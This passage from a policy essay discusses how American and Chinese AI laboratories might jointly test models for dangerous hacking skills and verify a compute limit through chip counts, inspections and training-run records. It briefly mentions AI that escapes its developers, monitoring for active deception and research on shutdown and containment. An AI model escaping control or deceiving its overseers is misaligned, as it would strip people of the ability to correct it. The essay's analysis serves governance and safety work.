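Each side should therefore write its own questions and keep them secret. The difficulty is that one side's questions might be easier. Both laboratories can check this by testing the same open-weight model, such as Kimi K3. If it passes 42 American questions and 38 Chinese ones, the two tests are probably about equally hard. With 100 questions and a pass rate near 40%, chance alone produces a typical difference of about

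√(2 × 0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.07,

or seven points. A gap of 20 points would mean that the laboratories need to revise their questions.

Some results are also more sensitive than others. A transcript of a successful attempt shows how to carry out an attack, so nobody should send one abroad while many computers remain unpatched. A rival can tell from an unreleased model's total score how far ahead its developer is. The developer need only disclose whether the model passed more than 30 items for the agreed purpose. Scores for released models are much less sensitive, and the British and American institutes published theirs for K3.

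A laboratory might want to keep even parts of its test method to itself, because the techniques that testers use to get the best performance out of a model can also improve a developer's product. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which began as a way of asking questions and is now part of how some models work. But withholding the best techniques makes the shared test less reliable. If the Chinese developer tests the same model without them and it passes only 25 items instead of 40, the developer will release it believing it is safe.

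The two sides could reduce this problem by sharing older, widely known techniques and accepting a lower limit, say 20 items, to allow for what the test misses. They might later use a sealed environment in which one side runs the other's questions without seeing them. Researchers have built early versions of these.

None of this prevents a developer from lying about its score. If the model is open-weight, the other side can download it and repeat the test, but a closed model's score has to be verified another way.

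### How the two countries could check an agreement

In 1988, before a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests came into force, American and Soviet scientists measured explosions at each other's test sites. This Joint Verification Experiment let them compare methods and helped arms control progress. AI researchers could do something similar long before their governments agree on any limit.

There are many ideas for how to check such a limit. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares the measures in eight proposals for international AI agreements, one of which lists up to a hundred measures. Most of the measures depend on frontier models requiring many chips, which are hard to hide when they run together because they use a lot of electricity and give off a lot of heat.

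Suppose the two countries agreed to limit the calculations in any one training run. They would start by declaring their data centres and how many chips each one contains. The other side could compare these declarations with sales records, electricity use and satellite images. The biggest problem is chips that nobody declares. Cunningham estimated that Kimi K3's initial training took about 2.4 × 10²⁵ calculations. An H100 performs at most 989 trillion a second, so if 10,000 of them ran at 40% of that speed, they would need

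2.4 × 10²⁵ ÷ (10,000 × 0.4 × 989 × 10¹²) ≈ 6 million seconds,

or 70 days. Yet Epoch AI's plausible range for the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents. The uncertainty alone is about 130 times the size of this hidden cluster. Chip counts would have to become far more precise before they could support a limit on training at that scale.

Inspectors can make counts more precise by visiting the buildings. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes inspections as usable now and cites the International Atomic Energy Agency, which combines visits with records of nuclear material, remote cameras and satellite images. But visits take a lot of work and cannot provide continuous monitoring. If inspectors visit a random tenth of all declared sites each month, they have only a 19% chance of reaching any particular site during a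 two-month training run (1 − 0.9²). They also need to find out what the chips are doing, because chips that serve customers look the same as chips that train a forbidden model.

Records of training runs could help to tell these apart. During training, a developer regularly saves a copy of the model's parameters. Suppose it also records which data the model saw between one copy and the next, and divides the run into 1,000 such steps. An inspector can pick a step, start from the saved copy, repeat the training on the recorded data and check that the result matches the next copy closely. If the developer has falsified 20 of the steps, an inspector who repeats 100 at random has a chance of about

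1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

of picking at least one of them. But repeating a tenth of a frontier run is expensive, and the inspector would have to handle the developer's data and code, which are among its most valuable secrets. Records also reveal nothing about a run that the developer never declared, so they are useful only together with a reliable count of chips.

A tamper-proof device attached to the chips might eventually confirm how a developer used them without revealing anything else, but Bucknall and colleagues call the development of such methods nascent. The strictest proposed audits would combine surprise visits, hardware checks and continuous monitoring for active deception. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes Brundage and co-authors, who call these audits "not yet technically and organizationally feasible."

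A limit on chips could also lose its effect as researchers find ways to train better models with less compute. Some proposals would therefore restrict the research itself. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that few people can advance the frontier and that they need compute to test their ideas, so inspectors could monitor both the experts and their compute. Monitoring the experts will become less useful if AI research is automated, as is likely.

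*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) combines these difficulties in a mathematical model of a pause between two rivals. Cooperation can last as long as the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. As the world's compute grows, a country that secretly breaks the agreement can reach the frozen frontier sooner. The other side then has less time to respond, so monitoring has to improve. In the model, safety research that both sides do equally and can verify keeps the agreement workable until month 25.5. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to month 31.8. These figures depend on assumptions that nobody can test yet, and the direction of the effect matters more than the exact numbers. A research dialogue could contribute to both the safety research and the reduction in monitoring costs, which makes it more valuable to people who want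 a slowdown than Huang's own reasons for it suggest.

### What sceptics say

People who distrust cooperation see Chinese AI itself as the danger. *Red Lines* (2026), from an American security think tank, calls advanced Chinese AI a serious and growing threat to national security and counts at least seven developers with formidable systems. If that is right, any help that makes those systems more reliable could harm the United States. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) says each country sees the other as the problem.

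Rivals can exchange a method without trusting each other if each can test it on its own. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that even an incident channel required only that the two sides acknowledge shared vulnerabilities. The threat that *Red Lines* describes comes partly from open-weight models, so Americans would benefit directly if Chinese developers tested those models more carefully.

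Espionage is a more practical worry, particularly since Huang's resignation. A visitor to OpenAI's offices may learn things the hosts did not plan to share, and an employee who befriends a foreign colleague may later be asked for secrets. The organisers can reduce this risk by meeting away from company premises, telling both governments who is attending and discussing only what they are willing to publish. Bucknall and colleagues similarly suggest developing verification tools in the open and paying people who find flaws in them, so that neither side can easily hide a backdoor. However, these precautions will make people less frank about their own accidents, which the other side often most needs to hear about.

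The China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) supports dialogue but warns that the Communist Party's goals seriously constrain Chinese companies and scientists. A Chinese researcher may be unable to report an embarrassing failure, or may present the party's view as a scientific one. The state's idea of safety also includes censorship, so American researchers who work on a joint standard for "safe" answers could end up helping to suppress political speech.

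That is a good reason to limit joint work to subjects such as shutdown and containment, where both sides can check results by experiment. Party control has not stopped Chinese groups from publishing unflattering tests of Chinese models, including DeepSeek's. Thorbecke argues that the party has its own reason to fear autonomous machines, because it is determined to stay in control. This is plausible for AI that escapes its developers, but less reassuring about AI that does what the party wants.

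The party's control might at least make it easier for Beijing to enforce whatever its scientists agree to, but China enforces AI rules unevenly. *Local detours on a narrow path*, an essay on how AI treaties might fail, says enforcement comes in campaigns that follow the leadership's priorities, though it considers China's regulation of civil nuclear power a success. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that no single American institution is clearly responsible for testing models or deciding on their release, and that the Chinese bodies with authority lack the skills to evaluate frontier models. Even if researchers agreed on an excellent test, they could have trouble finding an official in either country who can require it.

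Finally, sceptics expect China to gain more because American companies are ahead. Some past exchanges support this view. Bucknall and colleagues note that American joint ventures gave China's technology industry a significant boost. But Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing also produced deep residual networks in 2015, a design that greatly advanced AI in the United States and elsewhere. An exchange can also be worthwhile when one side gains more. If an American laboratory explains how to test an open-weight model for hacking skills and a Chinese developer then delays a dangerous release, the developer has learned more, but American hospitals and companies are among those who avoid attacks using the model.

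The argument for sharing is weaker for research that directly improves a model. Better ways of making an agent follow instructions over several days would also make it more capable at work and at hacking, so an American company has good reasons to keep them to itself. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) recommends that the official talks find ways to share AI research. Officials would do better to start with a short list of methods, such as those for isolating agents, scoring tests and reporting accidents, than to allow sharing of anything labeled safety research.
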